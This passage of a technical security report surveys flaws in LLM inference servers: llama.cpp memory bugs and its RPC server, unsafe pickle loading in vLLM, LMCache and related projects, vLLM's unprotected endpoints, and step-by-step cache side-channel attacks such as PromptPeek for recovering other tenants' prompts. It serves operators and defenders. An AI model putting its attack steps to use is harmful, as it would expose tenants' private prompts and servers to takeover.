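Tokarev and Itach rechecked all ten flaws in build b9445 on 1 June 2026. Four are in Android app sample code that many developers have copied, and these do not affect servers.

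| Error | Where it occurs | CVE | Status on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | Sleep mode | CVE-2026-43631, CVE-2026-43632 | Unpatched |
| Use-after-free | Android sample | CVE-2026-70640 | Partly patched |
| Integer overflow | Preparing a batch | CVE-2026-43627 | Unpatched |
| Integer overflow | Android sample | CVE-2026-70638 | Patched |
| Unchecked number in a request | Setting that limits repetition | CVE-2026-43628 | Unpatched |
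| Unchecked size in a saved file | Restoring a KV cache | CVE-2026-43629 | Unpatched |
| Unchecked ID in a saved file | Restoring other model state | CVE-2026-43630 | Patched |
| Freeing memory with the wrong routine | Android sample | CVE-2026-43622 | Patched |
| No check that the model loaded | Android sample | CVE-2026-70639 | Patched |

The Android use-after-free resembles the one in sleep mode. One thread frees the model's working data while another is still using it, for example when the user leaves the chat screen. Tokarev and Itach ran code inside the app with access to its private data, but they did not demonstrate code execution in llama-server.

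Two of the server flaws involve slot saving. When llama-server loaded a saved KV cache, it did not properly check the sizes in the file, so a false size could make it write past the end of a memory block. According to VulnCheck, the attacker needs write access to the directory with the saved files. That access is hard to get on a well-run server, but easier where several pods share the directory.

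In the related flaw, CVE-2026-43630, a false ID in the file made the server copy pieces of its memory into the log. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* rates the direct loss of confidentiality as low, but the log could contain memory addresses that an attacker could use to get around the address randomisation that protects against other flaws. The developers have fixed this flaw.

Tokarev and Itach stress that Ollama and hundreds of other programs use llama.cpp, but all ten flaws do not necessarily affect those programs. The two sleep-mode flaws are in llama-server itself, so a program that uses only llama.cpp's library does not inherit them. The integer overflow in batch preparation is in the library, but it threatens only programs that pass on a user's numbers without checking them.

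### Unchecked numbers in requests

CVE-2026-21869, which is separate from Cyera's ten findings, is an out-of-bounds write in llama-server that can be triggered without a model file or careful timing. When a conversation fills its slot, the server can discard older tokens, and the client can specify how many. The server did not check whether this number was negative. A negative number made it calculate a reversed range and write outside its block of memory. CIRCL's *llama.cpp has Out-of-bounds Write in llama-server* (2026) lists a crash or execution of an attacker's code as possible results.

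GitHub gave the flaw a score of 8.8, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 9.8. The scores differ only because GitHub's assumes that a victim has to do something for the attack to work, and NVD's doesn't. NVD's score fits the description better, since the attacker sends the number straight to the server.

No fix existed when the CVE record appeared on 7 January 2026, and NVD's *CVE-2026-21869 Detail* (2026) still includes that statement. tokenfeed's *llamacpp patches a flaw that let clients corrupt its memory* reports a later change that turns negative numbers into zero. The official entries do not confirm this change, so operators should check that their build includes it.

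Cyera found a similar error in a setting that discourages the model from repeating itself. An extreme value makes the server read memory before the start of a block. According to VulnCheck, this can crash the server for all connected users and distort the choice of tokens. The CVSS 3.1 score of 7.8 doesn't fit this description well. The score is based on an attacker who already has access to the machine and needs a victim's help, but in the description the request arrives over HTTP. It is also based on a serious loss of confidential data, which neither effect involves.

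### The disclosure dispute

Five of Cyera's ten findings were still unpatched in June 2026, although Tokarev and Itach had reported the first of them almost a year earlier. In July 2025 they told the llama.cpp maintainers about the integer overflow in batch preparation, and in October they contacted MITRE about identifiers. The maintainers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026. Two days later, Tokarev and Itach submitted the Android flaws, and the maintainers closed those reports the same day. The researchers reported the sleep mode flaw in about April, and the maintainers closed that report without a fix in about May. MITRE never assigned the identifiers, so the researchers went to the security company VulnCheck, which assigned them. Tokarev and Itach published their findings in August, along with their own patches for the five remaining flaws.

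The maintainers had good reason to close the Android reports, since they had replaced the sample code three weeks earlier, although Tokarev and Itach found that the new version still did not fully control access from several threads. The sleep-mode flaws, however, were in the current version of the server, and Tokarev and Itach do not say why the maintainers closed the sleep-mode report.

llama.cpp's maintainers explain in their *Security Policy* that volunteers run the project "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. They require a working demonstration with each report and do not accept reports written entirely by AI. Stanley (2026), who maintains another open-source project, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use language models to find flaws in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message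 to a security mailing list.

On 11 January 2026, the llama.cpp maintainers merged a change to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability", *security* (ngxson, 2026). For llama-server, the policy now excludes the web interface, experimental features, features not recommended for untrusted environments and bugs that can lead to denial of service. In the discussion of a follow-up change that day, ngxson wrote that the policy should cover servers on public networks, and gave the report behind CVE-2026-21869 as an example of what it still covered.

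The sleep-mode flaws are hard to classify under these rules. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated a crash, which the policy excludes, but they also influenced the address the server read from, and that could lead to something the policy covers. The maintainers could reasonably consider a takeover unproven, but that is a weak reason to leave the error unfixed, since its cause is clear and the researchers have published a patch.

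The policy also advises operators against using llama-server if it must be open to an untrusted network. This advice predates the January change, as llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* shows, and partly conflicts with ngxson's wish to cover public servers. The policy makes operators who run several models in shared memory responsible for keeping them apart, but its section on tenants barely covers many users sharing one model. An organisation that cannot trust all its users would need a separate server process for each group to keep the groups' prompts out of the same heap.

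### Patch status

The public records show no fix from the llama.cpp project for the sleep-mode flaws. VulnCheck's entries, last updated on 14 August 2026, link only to Cyera's patches. Red Hat (2026) listed CVE-2026-43631 as new on 12 August, with no fixed version. Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* lists its llama.cpp package as "undetermined", meaning Debian has not yet established whether the package is vulnerable. The developers may have fixed the flaws since then without these databases recording it.

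In the records, VulnCheck lists builds b7492 to b9060 as affected, but b9060 was only the latest build it considered, and Tokarev and Itach found both flaws in the later b9445. A scanner that relies on the listed range could report a vulnerable server as safe. Until the project confirms a fix, operators of any build should check whether sleep mode is on.

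## Unauthenticated internal connections in llama.cpp, vLLM and LMCache

An inference server that runs as a single process takes in outside data only through its public interface and its files. When an operator splits the server across several processes or machines, the parts exchange data over internal connections, and outside data can also enter through each of these.

A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits, more than most GPUs hold, so operators divide it among several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every token. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines because the two phases strain different parts of a GPU. The prefill machine then has to send each prompt's KV cache to the decode machine. Other operators keep a KV cache that several servers share.

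Developers generally assume that only their own components will use these connections, so the receiving program does not check who is connecting. vLLM's security documentation calls all traffic between machines "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Much of this traffic goes through PyTorch, which omits authorisation for speed, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. PyTorch may open a port on all of a machine's network addresses even when vLLM runs on a single machine.

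Anyone who can reach such a port can therefore pose as part of the server. Inside an organisation, that may include another tenant's program, since pods in a Kubernetes cluster can normally contact each other unless an administrator restricts them. The harm an attacker can do depends on what the receiving program does with a message.

### llama.cpp's RPC server

A remote procedure call (RPC) is a request for another program, often on another machine, to carry out an operation. The rpc-server program makes a machine's GPU available to llama.cpp programs on other machines, according to llama.cpp's *README.md*. An organisation with two 24 GB cards in different workstations can use it to run a model that is too large for either card alone.

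According to *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025), a client can have the server reserve a block of memory (a buffer), write a tensor into it, read a tensor back or copy one tensor to another. The client can also send a graph, which lists operations on tensors and the order in which to run them. The client specifies each tensor's dimensions and location as well as its contents. Even if the server had no flaws, anyone who could connect to it could use its GPU.

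When Rohlf examined the code in July 2025, the server identified each buffer by its memory address, which it sent to the client and expected back in later commands. This undermined the operating system's address randomisation. Rohlf proposed replacing the buffer addresses with random numbers, but tensor descriptions still leaked other addresses.

Rohlf also built a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many random messages. It quickly crashed the server by sending commands in an unexpected order and messages with an enormous declared size. Rohlf considered these crashes unexploitable and thought the design was the bigger problem, because it had neither authentication nor a sandbox.

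### A series of missing checks

The RPC server already had a history of serious flaws. In August 2024 the developers fixed errors that let a client read and write memory at addresses it chose. Another researcher, Ruikai Peng, later exploited a heap overflow.

In 2026, a flaw gave clients the same kind of access again. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026), the server normally compared a tensor's location with the limits of its buffer, but skipped this check if the tensor named no buffer. A client could then read and write anywhere in the process's memory and, with the addresses the server gave out, run its own code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, according to Lutra Security's *llama.cpp* (2026), and GCVE (2026) notes that a working demonstration exists and that attackers could automate the attack. The developers fixed the flaw in build b8492.

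CVE-2026-39909 is a use-after-free. A client can have the server store a graph and run it again later. The server did not check that the graph's buffers still existed before rerunning it, so a client could free them and make the graph operate on whatever had replaced them in memory. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) scores it 9.2 and lists builds before b8585 as vulnerable. The CVE record appeared on 21 August 2026, at least eleven weeks after the corrected code became public, since Cyera's researchers had tested the much later build b9445 on 1 June.

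The latest of these flaws is CVE-2026-137567. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that llama.cpp's RPC server skipped its bounds check when a client asked it to copy data into an empty tensor. The copy could then overwrite memory outside the buffer, which could crash the server or let the client take it over. The developers released the fix in build b12658 on 24 November, and VulnCheck published the flaw two days later with a score of 9.8. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and lists no public exploit. Faisal, citing an independent analysis, calls it the third critical flaw in the server in about five weeks.

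Operators who have never started rpc-server are not exposed to any of these. They still have a reason to install b12658, which includes a 21 November fix for CVE-2026-137057, a flaw that lets anyone who can reach llama-server hang it and use up its memory.

### Whether more checks would be enough

Each fix closed a real vulnerability, but judging by the record, more are likely. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the fix for CVE-2026-34159 made the server reject tensors without a buffer, but the server still did not check which operation a client requested or the settings for that operation. CVE-2026-137567 affects only builds from b11450 onwards, so it entered the code after the developers had fixed both earlier flaws.

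Smaller errors also remain. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes a crash caused by a tensor's dimensions, in the same function as CVE-2026-34159. The project's issue tracker automatically closed this report and the one behind CVE-2026-78147 because nobody had responded for some time. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) reports that a proposed fix for a third flaw, also a crash, is waiting to be accepted.

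A server could in principle check every field of every message, but the developers would have to anticipate every combination and order of the many fields a client controls, and do so again whenever they add a feature. Authentication would let only clients with a key exploit the memory errors, but it would not remove the errors. An intruder on one of those clients' machines could still attack the server, so the checks would remain necessary.

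In the README, the maintainers call llama.cpp's RPC server "fragile and insecure" and say never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. Gerganov (2025) added a similar warning to the project's security policy in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*. Until the RPC server has authentication, operators should assume that anyone who can reach its port can run programs on the host machine.

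### Why pickle is dangerous

vLLM is mostly written in Python, which checks memory bounds automatically. Its internal connections had a different weakness, and exploiting it took much less skill.

A Python program stores a request as an object, which might contain a list of tokens and some settings. To send the object to another process, the program has to convert it into bytes, and the receiver has to rebuild it. Python's pickle format can do this for almost any object with one command.

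A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calling a Python function with particular values. Some objects can't be rebuilt any other way. By default, pickle allows almost any function, including ones that run commands on the machine, so whoever writes the bytes can choose what the receiver runs. The attacker doesn't need to know memory addresses or get the timing right, because the attack uses a normal feature of pickle.

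Inspecting an object after loading it from a pickle does not protect the receiver, because any code in the pickle runs during loading. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy, another inference server, checked each message's type only after loading the pickle.

### Pickle in vLLM's internal connections

In 2025, researchers found this problem in several of vLLM's connections. Two flaws involved Mooncake, a system that moves KV caches between machines. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), from March, says that vLLM loaded pickles directly from the network when used with Mooncake. Six weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) described a similar flaw in the same integration, and said the connections were also open on all network interfaces. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) rates a third flaw, in a queue that carries messages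 between vLLM's processes, 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

PyNcclPipe, another component that transfers KV caches, could be exposed even if the operator gave its connection a private address, because PyTorch listened on all of the machine's addresses. When researchers reported this to PyTorch, its developers replied that the behaviour was intentional, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*.

vLLM's maintainers left one flaw, CVE-2025-30165, unfixed. It affects the older V0 engine when a model runs across several machines, but not the newer V1 engine. According to SecAlerts' *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025), they didn't fix it because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, few people ran it across several machines, and a fix would have required extensive changes. They advised anyone still using V0 this way to do so on a secure network.

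vLLM's documentation warns of a related risk in files. vLLM saves compiled code and other reusable data in cache directories, partly in formats that can contain code, and loads them without checking whether someone has altered them. If pods belonging to different tenants share such a directory, one tenant may be able to run code in another's server without using the network at all.

### ShadowMQ

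Many inference servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, for their internal connections. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and loads it as a pickle. In *ShadowMQ*, the security company Oligo describes finding this function in 2024 on an unauthenticated connection in Meta's Llama Stack. Oligo then found the same mistake, in nearly identical code, in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

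Oligo attributes the repeated flaw to developers copying code from each other. The evidence is good for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo says Modular borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) goes further and calls Meta's flaw the root cause. However, Oligo does not show that vLLM or NVIDIA copied anything from Meta, and developers could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently.

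Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in regular use. This shows that internal connections often end up on public networks. The scan only recognised ZeroMQ's opening message, though, and ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the total is not a count of vulnerable servers.

The companies repaired their products in different ways:

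| Product | Response, as Oligo reports it |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact format for data |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a code to each message that only holders of a secret key can produce |
| vLLM | Made the newer V1 engine the default |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
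| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No fix |

An internal connection needs both a replacement for pickle and authentication like NVIDIA's. Replacing pickle stops an outsider from running code, but the outsider can still connect and send ordinary commands. NVIDIA's approach rejects outsiders' messages, but an intruder who takes over one machine in the group also gets its key.

Reports of the problem continued after Oligo's. In February 2026, Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) described it in LightLLM, on the link between the machines that handle prefill and decode. In April, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) described a scheduler in KTransformers that loaded pickles from any sender. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described the same weakness in later versions of that scheduler.

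Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* reports two more vulnerabilities in SGLang, in the connections used for image generation and for splitting work between machines, and says that SGLang's maintainers had not responded. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) added another in a backup system for models spread over several GPUs. Most of these features are optional, so an ordinary installation on one machine may never open the vulnerable ports. An organisation is more likely to turn them on as its service grows and more tenants depend on it.

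### LMCache

LMCache is an add-on that stores KV cache entries so that vLLM and similar servers can reuse them. When it runs inside a single vLLM process, it opens no port for this purpose. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that vLLM's processes contact through ZeroMQ.

On 7 October 2026, the software company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192 in this mode. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the connection had no authentication and one kind of message contained a pickle. The server loaded the pickle while reading the message, before checking the message's type, so a single message from an unauthenticated sender could run code. The flaw affects versions from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, to 0.5.5. No fixed version existed when JFrog disclosed the flaw.

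JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to servers that other machines can reach. LMCache listens only on the local machine by default, but the project's Kubernetes example made it listen on every network interface. Operators who copied the example exposed their servers, much like those who follow llama.cpp's Docker example without restricting the port. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, so an attacker would have had complete control inside the container.

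The fix came nine days later in version 0.5.6, which replaces pickle with MessagePack and accepts only specified types of data, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The example installations now listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. The message format has also changed, so operators probably have to update LMCache at the same time as the programs that connect to it.

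OffSeq does not list authentication among the changes in 0.5.6. If there is none, a stranger who reaches the port can no longer run code this way but may still be able to use the cache. Cached keys and values can reveal the text they came from. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six other reports about LMCache, one of which alleged that anyone could access different tenants' cached data. The Hacker News found no confirmation from the maintainers for any of the six.

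### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM also leaves parts of its public interface open. llama-server requires its API key for everything except a short list of harmless functions. vLLM does the reverse and requires the key only for addresses that begin with certain words. Its documentation lists the rest:

| Function | Path | Key required |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, text completion, embeddings, list of models | Anything under /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere | Yes |
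| The same model functions, in a form compatible with Amazon's SageMaker | /invocations | No |
| Scoring, ranking and classifying text | /score, /rerank, /classify, /pooling, /generative_scoring | No |
| Pausing the server, cancelling requests | /pause, /abort_requests | No |
| Changing the model's weights | /update_weights | No |
| Converting text to tokens and back | /tokenize, /detokenize | No |
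| Version and current load | /version, /load | No |

Someone without a key can therefore use the model through /invocations and interrupt other people's work through /pause or /abort_requests. The documentation tells operators not to rely on the key alone. It recommends a reverse proxy that forwards only the paths users need and blocks everything else, including any path a later version or a plugin adds without a key check.

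Until recently, the key did not reliably protect even the paths it covers. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a way to use the main interface without a key in every vLLM version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. The authentication check relied on information about each request from the underlying web server software, and an attacker could exploit this to bypass the check.

Some optional features are riskier. vLLM's developer mode lets clients call the engine's internal functions, and the documentation warns operators never to enable it in production. vLLM can also offer a second interface, without authentication or encryption, through gRPC, a common system for remote procedure calls. Clients can use this interface to run the model, pause it or, in some setups, shut the engine down.

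A user of the public interface may also be able to reach internal ports. vLLM can fetch an image from a web address in a prompt, and unless the operator restricts the permitted domains, that address can point to a service on the internal network. The optional code interpreter runs model-written programs in a Docker container that may have access to the same network, so a prompt could lead the model to write code that contacts PyTorch's unprotected ports. An isolated network offers little protection if the public server is connected to it and will contact other machines at a user's request.

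### Denial of service against vLLM

A client can also stop a vLLM server for every tenant without taking control of it.

*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes CVE-2026-116177, which scores 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. A small compressed image file can expand to an enormous size when opened, so image software usually limits the number of pixels. vLLM had one such limit for the whole process, and the code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a group of NVIDIA models that accept pictures, changed it when that code started. A client could then send images that used up the machine's main memory and brought the server down. If that code runs only when an operator loads a Nemotron-VL model, as its purpose suggests, other vLLM servers are not vulnerable.

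Ferris recommends authentication for operators who cannot update, but vLLM's own key would probably not be enough, since /invocations offers the same model functions without requiring it. Ferris writes on 26 October that vLLM had released the patch that week, but The Hacker News dates version 0.30.0, which is much later than the patched version, to 22 September. The fix must therefore have been available for at least a month before the announcement, and operators who had kept vLLM up to date were already safe.

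Version 0.30.0 fixed a different crash, CVE-2026-105756, in servers that use LMCache's multiprocess mode. One request with a malformed cache_salt, a value that separates users' cache entries, could stop the engine for all users.

In three other cases, vLLM either had no limit on request size or applied it too late. The server read an entire audio upload into memory before comparing it with the 25 MB limit (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-55646*, 2026). A request with enough video frames makes the server run out of memory (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-5497*). Until version 0.26.0, clients with a valid key could put any number of prompts in one request (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-73559*, 2026). Separately, certain gRPC requests make the model produce a token that does not exist, which crashes the engine for all clients (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-54234*).

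An earlier fix in vLLM was narrow, like those to llama.cpp's RPC server. vLLM can accept embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, in place of text. Malformed embeddings could crash the server and possibly corrupt memory, so in 2025 the developers turned the feature off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), they did not add the missing check, so operators who turned the feature on remained vulnerable until version 0.13.0.

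vLLM now limits the size of images, audio and embeddings before it unpacks them. Some of its limits are generous. A single request can still ask for up to 16,384 separate answers, and the documentation suggests 64 or 128 for public servers. Limits on each request do not stop a tenant from sending a great many of them, so it also recommends that the reverse proxy restrict how often each client can send one.

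## Recovering another user's prompt from a shared KV cache

A tenant can sometimes work out another tenant's prompt by sending ordinary requests to the public interface, without exploiting a memory error or reaching an open internal port. Prefix caching speeds up a request when an earlier one began with the same text, and servers such as vLLM do not check by default whether both came from the same tenant. A user who sends a guess and gets an unusually quick answer can conclude that somebody else recently sent the same words.

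### How prefix caching works

A token's keys and values depend on the token itself and on every token before it. Two requests can therefore share stored results only from the first token up to the point where they differ. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how that server finds and reuses them:

1. vLLM divides a request's tokens into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and caches only full blocks.
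2. It calculates a hash for each block, which is a short fingerprint of the contents. The hash covers the block's own tokens and the hash of the block before it, so it stands for the whole text up to that point.
3. When a new request arrives, vLLM looks up the hashes of its blocks in a table, starting with the first. It reuses every matching block and stops at the first one it cannot find.
4. The model processes the remaining tokens. vLLM adds each newly filled block to the table, including blocks that contain part of the answer.
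5. Once no running request uses a block, vLLM puts it at the back of a queue of free blocks but leaves it in the table. When it needs memory, it takes the block at the front, which has usually gone unused the longest, and deletes its hash. This is called eviction.

Suppose a 100-token prompt shares its first 70 tokens with an earlier one. vLLM reuses four full blocks, or 64 tokens, and processes the other 36. The SGLang inference server stores prompts in a tree and can match them token by token, so it would reuse all 70.

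The saving shows up in the time to first token. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, approximate this time for a prompt with nothing in the cache as

time to first token ≈ a + b × L

Here L is the number of tokens in the prompt, a is the time for fixed work such as tokenising and scheduling, and b is the processing time per token. If m tokens come from the cache, the server saves about b × m. If b is 0.1 milliseconds, for illustration, reusing a 2,000-token document saves 200 milliseconds, which is easy to measure. One more matching token saves 0.1 milliseconds, which normal timing variation on a busy server can easily hide.

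### Guessing a prompt in parts

Suppose a clinic's software sends prompts of the form "Write a sick note for [name], who has [condition]", and a doctor has just requested a note for Mara Lindholm, who has shingles. An attacker with access to the same software knows the template and has lists of 500 names and 500 conditions that include hers.

The attacker can detect partial matches in the cache, and so can guess the name first and then the condition. With 500 candidates for each, this takes at most 500 + 500 = 1,000 attempts, compared with up to 500 × 500 = 250,000 for guessing the whole sentence at once. With n unknown parts and k candidates for each, the maximum falls from kⁿ to k × n. The attacker has to work from left to right, because no condition can match until the name is correct.

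vLLM's blocks should make this harder. If the name and the condition fall in the same block, the attacker sees no match until every token in the block is right, including any words after the condition. That brings back the 250,000 combinations, but the protection is accidental because it depends on where the block happens to end.

### How the order of replies reveals a match

Wu and colleagues presented PromptPeek, their attack on SGLang, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Besides ordinary user access, the attacker needs their own language model to suggest likely next tokens, and it must use the same tokeniser as the server's model. In the tests, the attacker and the server used the same model, which may have made the guesses somewhat better than a real attacker's.

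PromptPeek relies on the order in which the server handles requests and does not measure time. When more requests are waiting than the server can process at once, the SGLang scheduler that Wu and colleagues tested first serves those with the longest match in the cache. A one-token difference is enough to change a request's place in the queue.

Suppose the attacker has already recovered "Write a sick note for" and wants the next token. The test works like this:

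1. The attacker's model suggests likely continuations, such as common first names. It also picks one very unlikely token.
2. The attacker sends a group of identical filler requests ending in the unlikely token. These keep the server busy, so later requests have to wait, and they put the filler text in the cache.
3. The attacker sends the candidate names, followed by more filler.
4. The waiting filler requests match the cached filler text completely. A correct name matches the victim's prompt for just as many tokens, so it keeps its place ahead of the second group of filler. A wrong name matches one token fewer, and the scheduler moves it behind all the filler.
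5. If a candidate's reply arrives ahead of the second group of filler, the attacker adds that token to the known text and starts again.

The attacker also has to notice when the server evicts the victim's prompt, and can do so by checking whether an old wrong guess is still cached. The guess entered the cache after the prompt did, so if the server has evicted the guess, it has probably evicted the prompt as well.

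PromptPeek recovers whichever prompt is in the cache, so the attacker cannot normally choose the victim. This is less of an obstacle inside an organisation, where an attacker may know which template a colleague uses or may find the colleague's name in the recovered prompt.

### Success rates and number of guesses

Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests with Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and allowed at most 16 requests in a batch. They first simulated a service in which each user sent 40 requests every three hours. With up to 200 users, the attack recovered nearly all of each prompt. With more users, the recovered parts became much shorter because other people's requests pushed the prompts out of the cache. Limiting the GPU to less than 70 GB of memory had a similar effect.

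They measured the number of guesses separately, with only one victim using the server. The attack succeeded on average for 95% of prompts when the attacker knew nothing about them, and for 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted only the user's input. Both figures include partial recoveries. The counts of full recoveries give a clearer picture:

| Type of prompt | Prompts tested | Whole prompt recovered, nothing known | Average guesses | Whole input recovered, template known | Average guesses |
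|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 180 | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
| Role description and request | 153 | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| Instruction and text | 1,000 | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

On average across the three types, the attack recovered 66% of unknown prompts in full. It did worst on the fill-in-the-blank prompts, which came from an online marketplace and contained emojis, typos and odd formatting.

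A few difficult tokens account for most of the guesses. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but "Frank", the first part of "Frankish", took 4,093 when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt and 24 when the attacker had some background. The attack failed on a Turkish sentence in an English prompt, and had not found the first token after 1,200 guesses. The gender, age, weight and height that a user had entered in a fitness template took only 60 guesses in total.

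These counts exclude filler requests. With a batch limit of 16, each round needs more than 16 filler requests before the guesses and more than 16 after them. If the attacker tests one guess per round, as in this experiment, 60 guesses require more than 2,000 requests. Testing many guesses per round considerably reduces the total.

The attack also worked when Wu and colleagues repeated the role-description test with Llama 3 8B, a newer model whose KV cache takes up far less memory per token. It recovered all 153 prompts in full, although it needed 5,505 guesses on average because the server could hold many more guesses before evicting the victim's prompt.

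Wu and colleagues suggest that the scheduler could give priority only to requests that match several more tokens than the others. The attacker would then have to guess several tokens correctly at once. This would make the order of replies less useful to the attacker but would not remove the difference in response time.

### Timing attacks and model size

Yan and Zhang tested three attacks on SGLang without any defence. EarlyBird measures response times to find one token among 467 candidates. InputSnatch uses response times to find a name and a medical condition from two lists of 500, much like the clinic example. OptiLeak uses the order of replies and tries up to 10,000 candidates for each sensitive token. The percentages show how often each attack found its target:

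| Model | EarlyBird (time) | InputSnatch (time) | OptiLeak (order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

The two timing attacks work much better on larger models, which take longer to process each token, so a cache match saves more time. On the smallest model, the saving is too small to distinguish from ordinary timing variation. OptiLeak works on all three models because it doesn't depend on the size of the saving. The server processed one request at a time in these tests, which helps the attacker, so the timing results are probably close to a worst case for these models.

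Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, measured how well response times on vLLM distinguish cache matches from misses. The timing difference grew with the model's size and the length of the shared text, and was negligible for a model with half a billion weights. It was smaller on an H100 GPU than on the older A100, because the H100 processes uncached text faster. As requests per second increased, waiting times hid the difference on both GPUs. A busy server therefore has some protection, but an attacker can wait until traffic drops.

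### What else gets in the attacker's way

An attacker can reduce noise by measuring repeatedly. Yan and Zhang trained a simple classifier to distinguish matches from misses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 with ten measurements per guess and 0.96 with twenty. But a guess leaves its own text in the cache, so a second attempt would match the first. The attacker has to get the server to evict the guess before repeating it, and this may evict the victim's prompt too.

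The attacker also has to finish while the victim's prompt is still in the cache. Some servers move old cache entries to main memory or disk instead of deleting them, which avoids recomputing them but gives an attacker more time.

Rate limits can greatly slow the attack. If the attacker were limited to 40 requests every three hours, like the simulated users in Wu and colleagues' test, the 60 guesses in the fitness example would take four and a half hours even without filler requests, and the 1,502 guesses for an average role-description prompt would take more than four days. An attacker using PromptPeek would also struggle to fill the queue at that rate. However, an attacker with many accounts could avoid the limit, and a self-hosted server may have no limit unless the operator sets one in a reverse proxy.

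In a larger installation, the attacker's guess may go to a different GPU from the victim's prompt, where the cache holds nothing to match. This protects the victim less if the system sends each request to the GPU whose cache best matches it, as some systems do to avoid repeating work.

Finally, the attacker needs the prompt to begin predictably. A random string at the start would stop the attack at the first token, even if the rest were easy to guess. Shared templates and system prompts give the attacker a long correct beginning without any guessing.

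Pennas and colleagues estimated how predictable the secrets are. They blanked out personal details in four collections of real prompts and had a small language model fill them in. The model was right for 23% to 53% of the prompts with such details, depending on the collection. These figures show how often an attacker's candidates might include the answer, not how often a complete attack would work. The software that identified personal details may also have counted harmless ones, such as the names of politicians in news articles.

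### llama-server's count of reused tokens

llama-server caches prompts by default, and its replies include a field called cache_n, which gives the number of prompt tokens the server took from its cache. Whether this reveals anything about another user depends on whose text the server compares with a new request.

llama-server's slots have no owners, so a slot may still hold a conversation from someone else. Since October 2025 the server has also been able to keep earlier prompts in main memory. ggerganov (2025), in *server : host-memory prompt caching*, describes these as "extra slots". The server compares their beginnings with the new request and loads a stored prompt if that would save work.

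The design therefore suggests that cache_n can reveal part of another user's prompt, although this is an inference and not a test result. If a guess correctly continues a known beginning, and the server compares it with the victim's text, the count should be higher than for a wrong guess. Most prompts on a server begin with the same formatting tokens, and often the same system prompt, so a count above zero reveals nothing by itself. The attacker would look for a count higher than this common beginning explains.

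If the inference is right, cache_n is a better signal than response time. Yan and Zhang point out that response times can already indicate roughly how many tokens matched, but cache_n would give the exact number, regardless of noise or a fast GPU. The attacker could also test guesses one token at a time.

The attack would still be difficult in practice. The server may place the guess in a different slot, or match it with one of the attacker's own earlier guesses. A guess that does reach the victim's slot may overwrite the rest of the conversation from the first token that differs, leaving nothing further to test. Copies in main memory could give the attacker more attempts.

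A reverse proxy that removes cache_n from replies would hide the count but not the difference in response time. Turning off prompt caching removes both, but the server must then process every conversation from the beginning each time. Operators can also run a separate server for each tenant.

### When the cache returns the wrong text

A hash is much shorter than the text it represents, so two different texts can have the same hash. If this collision happens, vLLM reuses keys and values from the wrong text, and the model answers as if the prompt had begun differently. Collisions should be extremely rare, but in early 2025 vLLM's developers found that an attacker might be able to cause one deliberately.

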